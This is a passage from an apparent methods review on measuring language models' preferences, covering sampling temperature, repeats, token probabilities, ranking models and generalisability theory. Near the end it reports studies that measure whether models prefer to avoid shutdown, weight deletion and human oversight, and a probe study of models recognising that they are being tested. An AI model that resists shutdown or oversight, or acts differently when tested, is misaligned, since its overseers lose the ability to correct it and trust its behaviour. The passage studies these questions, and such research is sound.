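| Total for one answer per question | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 3/16 |

In the first case, lowering the temperature doesn't help a researcher who asks each question once, because the total variance is 1/4 either way. With 100 questions, the standard error of the score is 5 percentage points at both T = 0 and T = 1. Asking each question many times would reduce it to about 2.9 points at T = 1 but leave it at 5 points at T = 0, where the model would keep giving the same answers.

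In the second case, lowering the temperature does reduce the total slightly, from 2/9 to 3/16. But it also makes the score overestimate how often the model is right at T = 1 by more than 8 percentage points, and adding questions or repeats would not correct this.

Miller assumes that the questions are a sample from a larger set that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. A researcher who cares only about these questions can ignore the variance between them, and temperature zero then gives an almost noise-free figure. But that figure is the share of questions on which the model's favoured answer is correct, rather than the share of answers that are correct. Temperature makes little difference if the model is nearly certain about all the questions, because x is already close to 0 or 1. If the model reasons before answering, temperature zero also changes the reasoning, so it no longer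 simply rounds x up or down.

Miller recommends leaving the temperature alone and reducing the chance variance directly. If the model answers with a single token and the service provides token probabilities, the researcher can calculate the expected score from them and use that as the score, which removes the chance variance completely. Otherwise, the researcher should repeat each question and average the scores.

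Repeating questions at temperature zero can make results look more precise than they are. Didenko and colleagues asked most of their models 225 questions, 30 times each, at temperature zero, and the answers barely varied. They calculated that treating each model's 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so they analysed the data by question.

### Levels, rankings and context

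Results on temperature seem to conflict. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) used models to predict how people in different countries would answer survey questions, and found that lower temperatures made the predictions worse with every prompting method. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) studied nine models' preferences about flights, restaurants and products, and found that the main patterns in those preferences persisted across temperatures and under greedy decoding.

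Part of the explanation may be that the two studies measured different things. Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most probable option more often, which distorts the percentages that a survey prediction has to match. It is less likely to change which option is most probable, and it can't do so when replies are a single token. Conclusions about percentages therefore need more care than conclusions about how the options rank.

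*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of temperature with other influences. Five models chose between pairs drawn from 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "cooler people" or a higher life expectancy. The neutral version contained only the question. In the other versions, the model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The paper calls this surrounding task the deployment context. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing, and the researchers repeated each comparison 20 times in each context.

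For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, they also varied the wording and tried six temperatures from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, chance alone would produce seven or eight significant results in 150 tests, so there is little sign that temperature changed the model's country preferences. However, the main analysis kept only decisions that were the same in both option orders, about 80 per cent of the total. Temperature matters most when two options are nearly tied, and this filter is most likely to exclude those comparisons. The result therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that temperature rarely changes the preferences a model expresses consistently.

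Context affected all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. Relative to its own average, each model ranked countries in the Global South higher when writing a video script and countries in the Global North higher when it received only the question.

Trhlik and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving lives or receiving money. The models' overall rankings in different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average. But their exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome they would give up for another, were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. A researcher with a limited budget would probably learn more by adding a second context than a second temperature.

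Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent format effects. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026), models chose between policy proposals on behalf of real survey participants in Chile, France and Brazil. With three models at temperature zero, swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12.3 and 31.2 per cent of choices. A wider test on the Chilean data used nine models at three temperatures, and no setting was best on every measure of similarity to the human answers.

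### Models that ignore the setting

Some reasoning models don't let users control the temperature, and a researcher may not notice. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models an exam of 60 graduate economics problems, asking every version of each problem five times with the temperature set to zero. All requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards them to the companies that run the models.

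OpenAI's reasoning models, including the GPT-5 family, don't support the temperature setting, and requests sent directly to OpenAI return an error if they include it. When Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a request through OpenRouter with a temperature of 1.5, the model answered normally because OpenRouter had handled the unsupported setting without reporting it. DeepSeek R1 accepts the setting, but according to its developer's documentation it has no effect. Two identical requests to R1 at temperature zero gave the same final answer with different derivations, and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13 per cent. In pilot runs, R1's final answer changed between repeats in about one case in five.

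A study that reports "temperature zero" for a mixed group of models may therefore be comparing greedy answers from some with ordinary samples from others. Akimitsu found that an irrelevant passage in a problem made reasoning models slightly less consistent, while models without a reasoning mode became somewhat more likely to repeat the same answer. The difference may come from the reasoning, but decoding may also contribute, since a model that really runs at temperature zero has less room to vary. Didenko and colleagues list GPT-5 among the models they tested at temperature zero, but the setting presumably had no effect on it.

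Results can also look more robust than they are when the temperature setting is not applied. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports that simulated survey answers from GPT, Gemini and Grok were highly stable at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. This stability is evidence of robustness only for models in which the setting took effect.

The lack of an error message doesn't show that the temperature setting took effect, so researchers should check the documentation and run a test. For a model that answers with a single token, they can take an item on which its answers vary and ask it 100 times at a low temperature and 100 times at a high one. A model that chooses metaphors 70 per cent of the time at T = 1 should choose them about 85 times at T = 0.5 and about 60 times at T = 2, a gap too large to be chance. For a reasoning model, they can check whether repeated replies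 to the same prompt become more alike at the lowest setting.

If the model ignores the setting, the report should describe the answers as samples at the provider's default, with the temperature not adjustable, even if the request specified zero. The researcher should then repeat each question as for any other sampled answer. Akimitsu's records suggest what else to keep for each request:

- The exact model and the company that ran it. A gateway can send repeats of one question to different companies, and some run models at reduced numerical precision, which can change the answers.
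- The date and the identifier of the request, because providers update models without changing their names.
- The number of reasoning tokens, if the provider reports it.
- The reason the model stopped. In Akimitsu's pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the length limit on three of six requests before it had finished answering. Counting such replies as wrong answers or refusals would add an error that has nothing to do with temperature.

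## Deciding how many times to repeat a question

A model asked the metaphor item ten times might choose metaphors (A) seven times and sorting (B) three times. The researcher then has to decide how stable this result is, whether ten answers are enough, and what to infer about the model from the split. Researchers commonly measure stability in four ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
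| Share of the most common answer | 7 / 10 | 0.70 |
| Flip | Does any answer differ from the rest? | Yes, so the item counts towards the flip rate |
| Pairwise agreement | (21 + 3) / 45 | 0.53 |
| Entropy | −(0.7 × log2 0.7 + 0.3 × log2 0.3) | 0.88 bits |

Seven A's and three B's form 45 pairs, of which 24 match (21 pairs of A's and 3 pairs of B's), so pairwise agreement is 0.53. This estimates how often two researchers who each asked once would record the same answer. Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. It is 0 when all the answers are the same, 1 bit when two answers are equally common, and can be higher when there are three or more different answers. If one of the three B's had been "it depends", the share of the most common answer would still be 0.70, but pairwise agreement would fall to 0.49 and entropy would rise from 0.88 to 1.16 bits.

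The flip rate depends on the number of repeats. If a model answers A 95 per cent of the time, the question has about a 10 per cent chance of getting different answers in two repeats and a 40 per cent chance in ten, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of repeats aren't directly comparable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) instead uses "flip rate" for the share of a question's answers that differ from the most common one, which would be about 5 per cent here.

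### How precision grows with repeats

Seven A's in ten are compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. A 95 per cent confidence interval describes that range, and the Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. If p is the observed share and n the number of repeats, its limits are

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96.

| Answers for A | 95 per cent interval |
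|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| 35 of 50 | 0.56 to 0.81 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

Even after twenty answers, the researcher can't rule out that the model chooses sorting more often than metaphors. If all ten of ten answers are A, the interval for the probability of choosing A runs from 0.72 to 1, which is weak evidence that the model almost always chooses A.

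A researcher can choose the number in advance from the largest acceptable margin of error, m. About 1/m² answers are enough whatever the true rate is. A margin of 10 percentage points takes 100 answers, 5 points take 400, and 3 points take about 1,100. If a pilot suggests a rate near p, the more exact figure is 3.84 × p(1 − p)/m², which is about 140 answers for a rate of 90 per cent and a margin of 5 points.

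Finding which of two answers is more common can take far fewer answers. If the model gives answer A 70 per cent of the time, a sample of 15 has a 95 per cent chance of showing a majority for A. If it gives A 55 per cent of the time, the same confidence takes about 270 answers. Yagubyan estimated the number needed by collecting 50 verdicts per question and checking how often a smaller sample had the same majority. On average, samples of 11 had the same majority as the full 50 in 95 per cent of cases, and the more variable questions needed 15. These figures are probably a little low, because the smaller samples came from the same 50 verdicts they were compared with.

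Detecting rare answers takes the most repeats. An answer that the model gives 2 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in about 150 repeats. This matters in safety research, where the researcher may be looking for a single harmful reply.

All these calculations assume that the repeats are independent, so each one has to start a new conversation. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), models that process both images and text solved 200 mathematics problems, then reasoned and answered again with their earlier replies still in the context. From the second round on, they gave their answers a probability close to 1. Repeats would also be worthless if the provider stored replies and returned copies of them for identical requests.

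### What repeated questions have shown

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked multiple-choice questions ten times each at three temperatures. They counted a question as consistently answered if the model picked the same option at least nine times. The table gives the share of such questions in MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
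|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

The overall scores did not reveal this instability. At T = 0.3, the standard deviation of Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy between runs was only 0.2 percentage points, although its answers to a fifth of the questions were inconsistent. Gains on some questions offset losses on others. Consistent answers could also be wrong. At the same temperature, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same wrong answer at least nine times to 18 per cent of the questions.

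Pinhanez and colleagues treat nine matching answers out of ten as equivalent to 99 per cent consistency. This is too generous, because a model that gives its most common answer 90 per cent of the time passes the test on 74 per cent of attempts, and one that gives it 80 per cent of the time still passes on 38 per cent. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the questions may have been in the larger models' training data. Those models' near-perfect consistency may not extend to questions about preferences, which have no correct answer to memorise.

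Instability tends to be concentrated in a few items. Yagubyan had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judge which of two responses was better on 29 tasks, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the most common one for that question, but the median was 4 per cent for one model and 6 per cent for the other. Eight questions for the first model and ten for the second got the same verdict every time, while eight for each model had a disagreement rate above 20 per cent. The highest rate was 56 per cent, which could pass 50 per cent because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality and varied which came first, so the averages may overstate chance variation in ordinary use.

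*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same concentration in Jev, a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a marking criterion. Over five passes through one set of answers, about 3 per cent of Jev's verdicts changed, and the average probability for each of these was between 0.4 and 0.6.

In a two-stage design, the researcher asks every item about ten times, then collects perhaps 100 more answers for those that split. The final estimates for these items should use only the new answers, because selecting items that split makes their first-round answers look more evenly divided than they should. The researcher should also ask a random sample of the unanimous items again, since some will have been unanimous by chance.

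Researchers also need to repeat questions to measure how other changes affect the answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gave three commercial models multiple-choice questions in four option orders, and repeated the questions in one of those orders. For two of the models, asking again in the same order changed the answers about as often as changing the order did. Without the repeat, all of the changes in the answers would have looked like effects of option order.

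Some results appear to settle much faster. In their study of travel and shopping preferences, Huang, Diggans and colleagues ran each prompt up to 20 times at T = 0.2. The leading destinations stabilised within a few replies, while unlikely ones kept appearing. For travellers from Indianapolis, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters named 19 destinations in one reply and 32 across all 20. One with 8 billion parameters named 29 in one reply and 100 across all 20.

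However, these models wrote out probabilities for a list of 300 airports in every reply instead of choosing one destination, so each reply contained far more information than a single A or B. The finding is a good reason to use few repeats when a model writes out a whole distribution, and to be cautious about the unlikely options in it, but it doesn't show that five forced choices are enough. The probabilities a model writes down may also differ from how often it would choose each option.

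### Using token probabilities instead

If the reply is a single token and the provider reveals the token probabilities, one request can replace hundreds of repeats. A probability of 0.70 for A at T = 1 is the rate at which the model would answer A, with no sampling error. The main obstacle is getting access to these probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) reported that OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, but that Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning models it tested didn't offer this.

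The probabilities can also mislead, because a model doesn't always begin its reply with the answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six early Llama 2 and Mistral models on 414 opinion questions from American surveys, and compared the option with the highest probability at the first token with the answer the model then wrote. The two differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. Some replies opened with a word such as "Sure", and many were refusals. An example reply in the prompt could also distort the probabilities. When the example was "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model favoured C at the first token about 85 per cent of the time.

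Shuffling the options changed the written answers less than the first-token answers in five of the six models. Some of that stability may have come from refusals, which counted as a single answer and made up about half of the smallest model's replies. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found written answers more robust than first-token answers where the two disagreed, and about equally robust where they matched.

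Newer models' answers still change with the order and labels of the options, but how much depends on how the answer is collected. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict how particular people would answer political surveys. They changed the order and labels of the options and measured agreement between versions with a form of kappa. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.53 when the software allowed only valid options at the first token, and 0.74 when the model wrote a valid option into a fixed template. Reasoning models were especially likely to give invalid answers under the token-probability methods.

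*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the ratings that models wrote at temperature zero with the probabilities they assigned to each rating. Qwen3 8B wrote its most probable rating for 95 to 99 per cent of items, but OLMo did so for as few as 58 per cent. Some of the disagreement arose because a model may write a number on a 0 to 100 scale in several tokens, and the most likely first token may not be the start of the most likely number.

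A simple check is to add up the probabilities of all the permitted answers. If A and B have a combined probability of 0.98, the ratio between them describes nearly every reply. If they total only 0.05, the ratio describes a small minority of replies, because the model would usually have written something else. Sampling 100 answers to each of a few items is also worthwhile. If A has a token probability of 0.70, about 60 to 80 of the 100 answers should be A.

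Token probabilities can't replace repeated sampling when the model reasons before answering, because the answer's probability depends on which reasoning the model writes. According to *The Cost of Reasoning*, reasoning that builds strongly towards a conclusion raises the probability of the matching answer, though less than repeated rounds of answering do. The probability measured after one piece of reasoning can therefore make the model look more certain than its repeated answers would.

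### Token scores as utilities

Economists have used the softmax formula since the 1970s to describe how people choose between products or ways of travelling. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, apply this theory, known as discrete choice, to language models. Each option i has a total utility

U_i = u_i + T × e_i

where u_i is the option's fixed value and e_i is a random shock from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel. If a chooser always takes the option with the highest total, the probability of each choice is exactly the softmax formula with temperature T. The token's score plays the part of u_i. With two options at T = 1, a 70/30 split corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85.

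A researcher can read u_i directly from a downloadable model. For commercial models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the u_i values from repeated answers, just as economists have to infer them from people's choices.

Twelve models chose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another with 12 and 20 per cent. All the models were averse to risk, to different degrees. They almost always avoided an investment that had both a lower return and a higher risk, and their choices rarely formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But moving an option in the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. The order of preference was more stable than its strength, so a result such as a 70/30 split is the most likely to change with the presentation.

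The mathematical match holds for every token a model writes, including the next word of a recipe, so it is not itself evidence of a preference. Buchanan and Foster accept this and treat consistency across choices as something to test. Whether u_i should be called a "utility" depends on the results of those tests.

### Three readings of a 70/30 split

Even if we asked a question 10,000 times and the model answered A 7,000 times, we wouldn't know why it divides its answers this way. There are at least three possible explanations, and we can only tell them apart by asking different questions.

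| Reading | Source of the split | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| A weak preference with noise | Metaphors have a slightly higher value, but random variation sometimes reverses the choice | The split is similar in both option orders, and results against other tasks fit a single ranking |
| Indifference | The model has no preference, and an irrelevant feature decides | The split changes with the order, labels or wording, and a small improvement to either task decides the choice |
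| A mixture of orderings | Some replies follow a ranking with metaphors on top, others a different one | Results against other tasks fit several rankings better than one |

A model with no preference between two tasks could still split its answers 70/30, or give the same one every time, because language models are poor at producing random choices. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked Qwen3, with its reasoning switched off, to pick numbers at random from 1 to 100, and the model picked 42 every time.

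In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between receiving a sum of money and receiving a car, presenting the options in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. When the sum was $3,000, it answered A in both orders, so its choice depended only on position. This looks like indifference, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have learned to express indifference by always answering A or always answering B. They support this by showing that averaging the two orders makes a model's other choices easier to predict.

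The evidence supports averaging, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model learned a strategy. A constant bias towards the letter A would also show only when the model's preference is weak, and it would produce the same results even if the model slightly preferred the car to $3,000.

### The Thurstonian model

Mazeika and colleagues take the first reading, a preference with noise, for their main analysis. They use a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

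P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. A 70/30 split means that the value inside Φ is about 0.52. If both variances are 1, the two means differ by 0.52 × √2, or about 0.74.

This formula can fit any single split, whatever caused it, so testing the model requires fitting the same values to many comparisons. For example, if metaphors beat sorting 70 per cent of the time, sorting beats proofreading 70 per cent of the time and all variances are equal, metaphors should beat proofreading about 85 per cent of the time.

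Mazeika and colleagues fitted the formula to the choices of 23 models between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. They asked most questions ten times in each order at a temperature of 1. These samples provide little information about any one pair, but each outcome appears in several comparisons, which together give a more precise estimate of its mean. In tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the estimated means barely changed with temperature. GPT-4o's means were more sensitive to the number of repeats.

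The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, also became rarer with size and fell below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. This is good evidence that a single ranking captures most of those models' choices. But fitted utilities can predict the majority choice well and still get the exact percentages wrong, and a mixture would show up in the percentages.

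### Testing a single ranking against several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue for the third reading. In an invented example of the kind of pattern they looked for, a model ranks metaphors first, sorting second and proofreading last in 70 per cent of replies, and sorting first, proofreading second and metaphors last in the other 30 per cent. Metaphors then beat sorting 70 per cent of the time and sorting always beats proofreading, but metaphors beat proofreading only 70 per cent of the time.

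A single ranking with the same amount of noise for every option can't produce these figures. Under such a ranking, the top option would beat the bottom one at least as often as the top beats the middle or the middle beats the bottom, whichever is more often. Here that would be 100 per cent of the time, so the 30-point shortfall violates a rule called strong stochastic transitivity.

Chawla and colleagues had seven models with downloadable weights compare every pair among 50 items in four subjects: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They used four wordings and both option orders, then simulated the shortfalls that a single noisy ranking would produce by chance. The real shortfalls were larger in nearly every combination of model and subject, even when they analysed each wording and order separately.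 The typical excess ranged from 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points, so some violations were clear but tiny.

They next fitted a formula in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, with some answers decided by a coin toss. The formula predicted the results for pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car.

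These results count against a single ranking with equal noise. They don't rule out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because it gives each outcome its own variance. In the invented example, if only the value of metaphors fluctuates and sorting stays just above proofreading, that model also gives rates of about 70, 100 and 70 per cent. It can't produce a cycle of majorities, however. Chawla and colleagues show one in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. They don't report how well a ranking with unequal variances would have predicted the omitted pairs.

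The mixture doesn't explain all the violations either. Gemma 4 31B broke the single-ranking rule on the runaway car by more than chance allows, yet its fitted mixture needed only one ranking. The same was true of OLMo 3 7B on half-lives. Something else must have caused these violations, possibly noise that affects related items together, which Chawla and colleagues say their method can't separate from a mixture.

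A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. The method also found several rankings for questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one, which looks more like confusion about one city than a difference of opinion. A model that answers without reasoning computes one set of probabilities for each prompt, rather than first picking a ranking. The rankings summarize how those probabilities vary between prompts.

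A researcher trying to explain a 70/30 split will therefore learn more from adding a third and fourth task than from repeating the same pair another thousand times. The researcher can compare all the tasks with one another in both orders, fit both a Thurstonian model with unequal variances and a mixture model to the same answers, and check which better predicts answers to pairs left out of the fitting. If they predict equally well, the data support the 70 per cent figure but no particular explanation of it.

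## Estimating how much of a measured preference comes from the format

Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices and found coherent preferences in large models, whereas *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used a points game and mostly did not find them. The two studies also differed in their questions and models, so comparing them can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the format.

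A crossed design can estimate how much of a measured preference comes from the format. The researcher gives the same models the same items through several instruments, repeats every combination, and calculates how much of the variation in the scores comes from each source.

### What a crossed design separates

Suppose we measure how strongly two models, P and Q, prefer writing metaphors to sorting words, once with a forced choice and once with ratings. The invented figures below give each measured preference on a common scale, after enough repeats to remove chance variation.

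| | P, forced choice | P, ratings | Q, forced choice | Q, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format shifts both models equally | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Format shifts only P | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, switching to ratings lowers the lead by 2 points in both models. The researcher can't say how much either model likes metaphors without naming the format, but P likes them 2 points more than Q in both formats. In the second row, P likes metaphors 2 points more than Q with forced choice and 2 points less with ratings, so which model appears to like them more depends entirely on the format.

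Generalisability theory extends this reasoning to many models, items and instruments. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s and 1970s for tests of people, where a pupil's mark may depend on the examiner and the choice of questions as well as on the pupil. The theory calls such conditions facets, and treats the ones in a study as a sample from all those the researcher might have used. It breaks down the score that model m gives outcome o through instrument i, in one repeat, as follows:

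score = average + m + i + o + mi + mo + io + mio + e

The single letters are overall effects. For example, i is high if an instrument raises every score. The combinations are interactions:

- mo is the part of a model's preference for an outcome that differs from other models' preferences and stays the same across instruments.
- io is a shift that an instrument causes in all models' scores for an outcome, as in the first row of the table.
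- mio is a shift that depends on the model, the instrument and the outcome together, as in the second row.
- e is the variation between repeats.

Each term has a variance component, the amount of variation it contributes. Researchers can't calculate these components directly from averages, because averages still contain some noise. The standard method computes a mean square (MS) for each term, a measure of variation that also includes contributions from the terms below it. With n_i instruments and n_r repeats, the expected values are

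MS_mo = σ²_e + n_r σ²_mio + n_i n_r σ²_mo

MS_mio = σ²_e + n_r σ²_mio

so subtracting the second from the first and dividing by n_i n_r leaves σ²_mo. The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, which a variance can't be. Researchers usually set it to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does in a study of automated essay scoring. A zero means that the study could not distinguish the effect from noise, and the effect may still exist.

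### Five ways of asking about the same outcomes

Hung applied this design to 15 outcomes that might matter to a model's welfare. They covered continuity (such as shutdown and deletion of the numerical weights that define the model), autonomy (such as human oversight), quality of experience (such as repetitive work and criticism) and identity (such as memory across conversations).

The eight models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, which Nous Research built by training the same Llama base model differently. Hung used a temperature of 1.0, left reasoning on, and asked every model about every outcome with five instruments, using each instrument five times.

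| Instrument | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Say which of two described states of the world it would prefer | Utility from a Thurstonian model |
| Numerical scale | Play a points game in which one option also brings the outcome, with its intensity given as a number | Intensity at which the model changes its choice |
| Verbal scale | Play a similar game with the intensity described in words | Intensity at which the model changes its choice |
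| Exchange rate | State the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another | Logarithm of the rate |
| Self-prediction | Predict which of two outcomes it is about to choose | Utility from a Thurstonian model |

The forced-choice wording comes from Mazeika and colleagues, and the numerical scale from Mikaelson and colleagues. In their game, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. They tell the model that the goal is to maximise points, but that picking 3 also has a consequence, such as a shutdown ranked from 0 to 10. A model that avoids shutdown should stop picking 3 once the rank is high enough. The verbal scale follows a 2024 study by Keeling and colleagues, who used phrases from "extremely mild" to "excruciating".

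A repeat in this study is one complete round of an instrument and takes more than one answer. A round of the numerical scale took five questions per outcome, and a round of forced choice took 60 comparisons per model. Hung collected 11,400 answers and aimed to turn them into 3,000 scores. The scores had different units, so Hung standardised them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each combination of model and instrument.

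All five instruments measure stated preferences in a fixed format. Hung also ran an open-ended retirement interview, which produced transcripts but no scores, and planned a behavioural task that was never built. The results therefore can't show how closely free-text answers or behaviour would match the preferences measured by the five instruments.

### Refusals and missing scores

GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek each gave usable answers at least 98.5 per cent of the time. Llama did so 91.1 per cent of the time, Claude 63.3 per cent and Hermes 37.1 per cent. Claude refused 18.4 per cent of the questions and answered another 14.7 per cent in the wrong form. Hermes mostly answered in the wrong form, and about a third of its replies reached the length limit.

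Across all models, 92.3 per cent of answers on the verbal scale were usable, compared with only 71.9 per cent when the model had to state an exchange rate. All of Claude's usable exchange rates were zero. Claude may have been declining to trade, but we can't tell from identical scores which outcomes it prefers.

Hung could not calculate 158 of the 3,000 scores. Hermes was missing 30.4 per cent of its scores and Claude 10.4 per cent, which leaves about five missing scores for Llama. Hung's method needs a score in every cell, so the main analysis excluded all three models. Claude was left out even though Anthropic is the developer that has promised to ask its models about their retirement.

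Llama didn't have to be excluded over a handful of missing scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of safety tests, used restricted maximum likelihood, a method that tolerates gaps, to put a model with missing results back into the analysis. The method would have worked less well for Claude, because scores lost to refusals are unlikely to be missing at random.

### Dividing the variance

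For the remaining five models, Hung estimated these components:

| Source | What it means | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Preferences shared by all models and instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome | Differences between models that persist across instruments | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | Shifts that an instrument causes in all models | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
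| Model by instrument by outcome | Differences between models that change with the instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual | Variation between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Hung's main result concerns the differences between models, which appear in the second and fourth rows. The share that depends on the instrument is

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

or 87.6 per cent. The other 12.4 per cent would survive a change of instrument. Variation between repeats is not part of this calculation, so the result does not simply mean that the answers were noisy.

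The same components give the generalisability coefficient, which is the share of variance in a measured profile that would recur with newly drawn instruments and repeats. The profile here is the way a model's scores across the 15 outcomes differ from those of other models. The formula is

G = σ²_mo / (σ²_mo + σ²_mio / n_i + σ²_e / (n_i n_r))

With five instruments and five repeats, the calculation is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131) = 0.348. With one instrument and one repeat, it is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.051, so about a twentieth of the variance in the measured profile reflects lasting differences between models. The conventional minimum is 0.70 for research and 0.80 when a decision about an individual case depends on the measurement.

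### More repeats or more instruments

More repeats reduce only the last term in the formula, so with one instrument the coefficient cannot exceed 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963), or about 0.12, however many repeats are run. Adding instruments reduces both error terms.

| Instruments | Repeats of each | Rounds per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.118 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.124 |
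| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.516 |
| 38 | 5 | 190 | 0.802 |

Ten instruments used once each would do as well as five used five times each, with 10 rounds per model instead of 25. But a new instrument takes time to write and test, while a repeat takes only computing time. A coefficient of 0.80 would require 38 instruments, and Hung counts only four families of instrument in the published research.

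*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found the same pattern in a different kind of measurement. Some researchers look for a signal in a model's internal activity that it recognises it is being tested. They do this by comparing its activity on prompts explicitly presented as tests with its activity on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël varied the wording of these prompts in four small Qwen models. With one wording and one set of test items, the coefficient for comparing models was 0.018. It would rise only to 0.021 with unlimited items, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings.

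### Comparison with simulated data

The results would depend somewhat on the instrument even if all five measured the same thing, because the estimates are noisy and some instruments are less precise than others. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size. Each simulated model had one fixed set of preferences that determined its scores on every instrument.

The instrument share averaged 0.278 in these simulations. It was below 0.365 in 95 per cent of them and never exceeded 0.442, so noise and unequal precision are unlikely to explain the real figure of 0.876.

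The exact size of the gap is less informative, because it depends on how different the simulated models' preferences were. If those preferences had been more similar, the same amount of noise would have accounted for more of the differences between models, raising the simulated shares.

The result also did not depend on any single instrument or model. The share stayed between 0.813 and 0.934 when Hung removed one instrument at a time, and between 0.784 and 0.925 when Hung removed one model at a time.

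### Which instruments and outcomes agreed

Hung averaged each instrument's scores over all eight models and compared the resulting profiles. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two points games at 0.86. There was little agreement between these families. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical scale and −0.29 with the verbal one. A researcher who had checked forced choice only against self-prediction might have mistaken their close agreement for strong confirmation.

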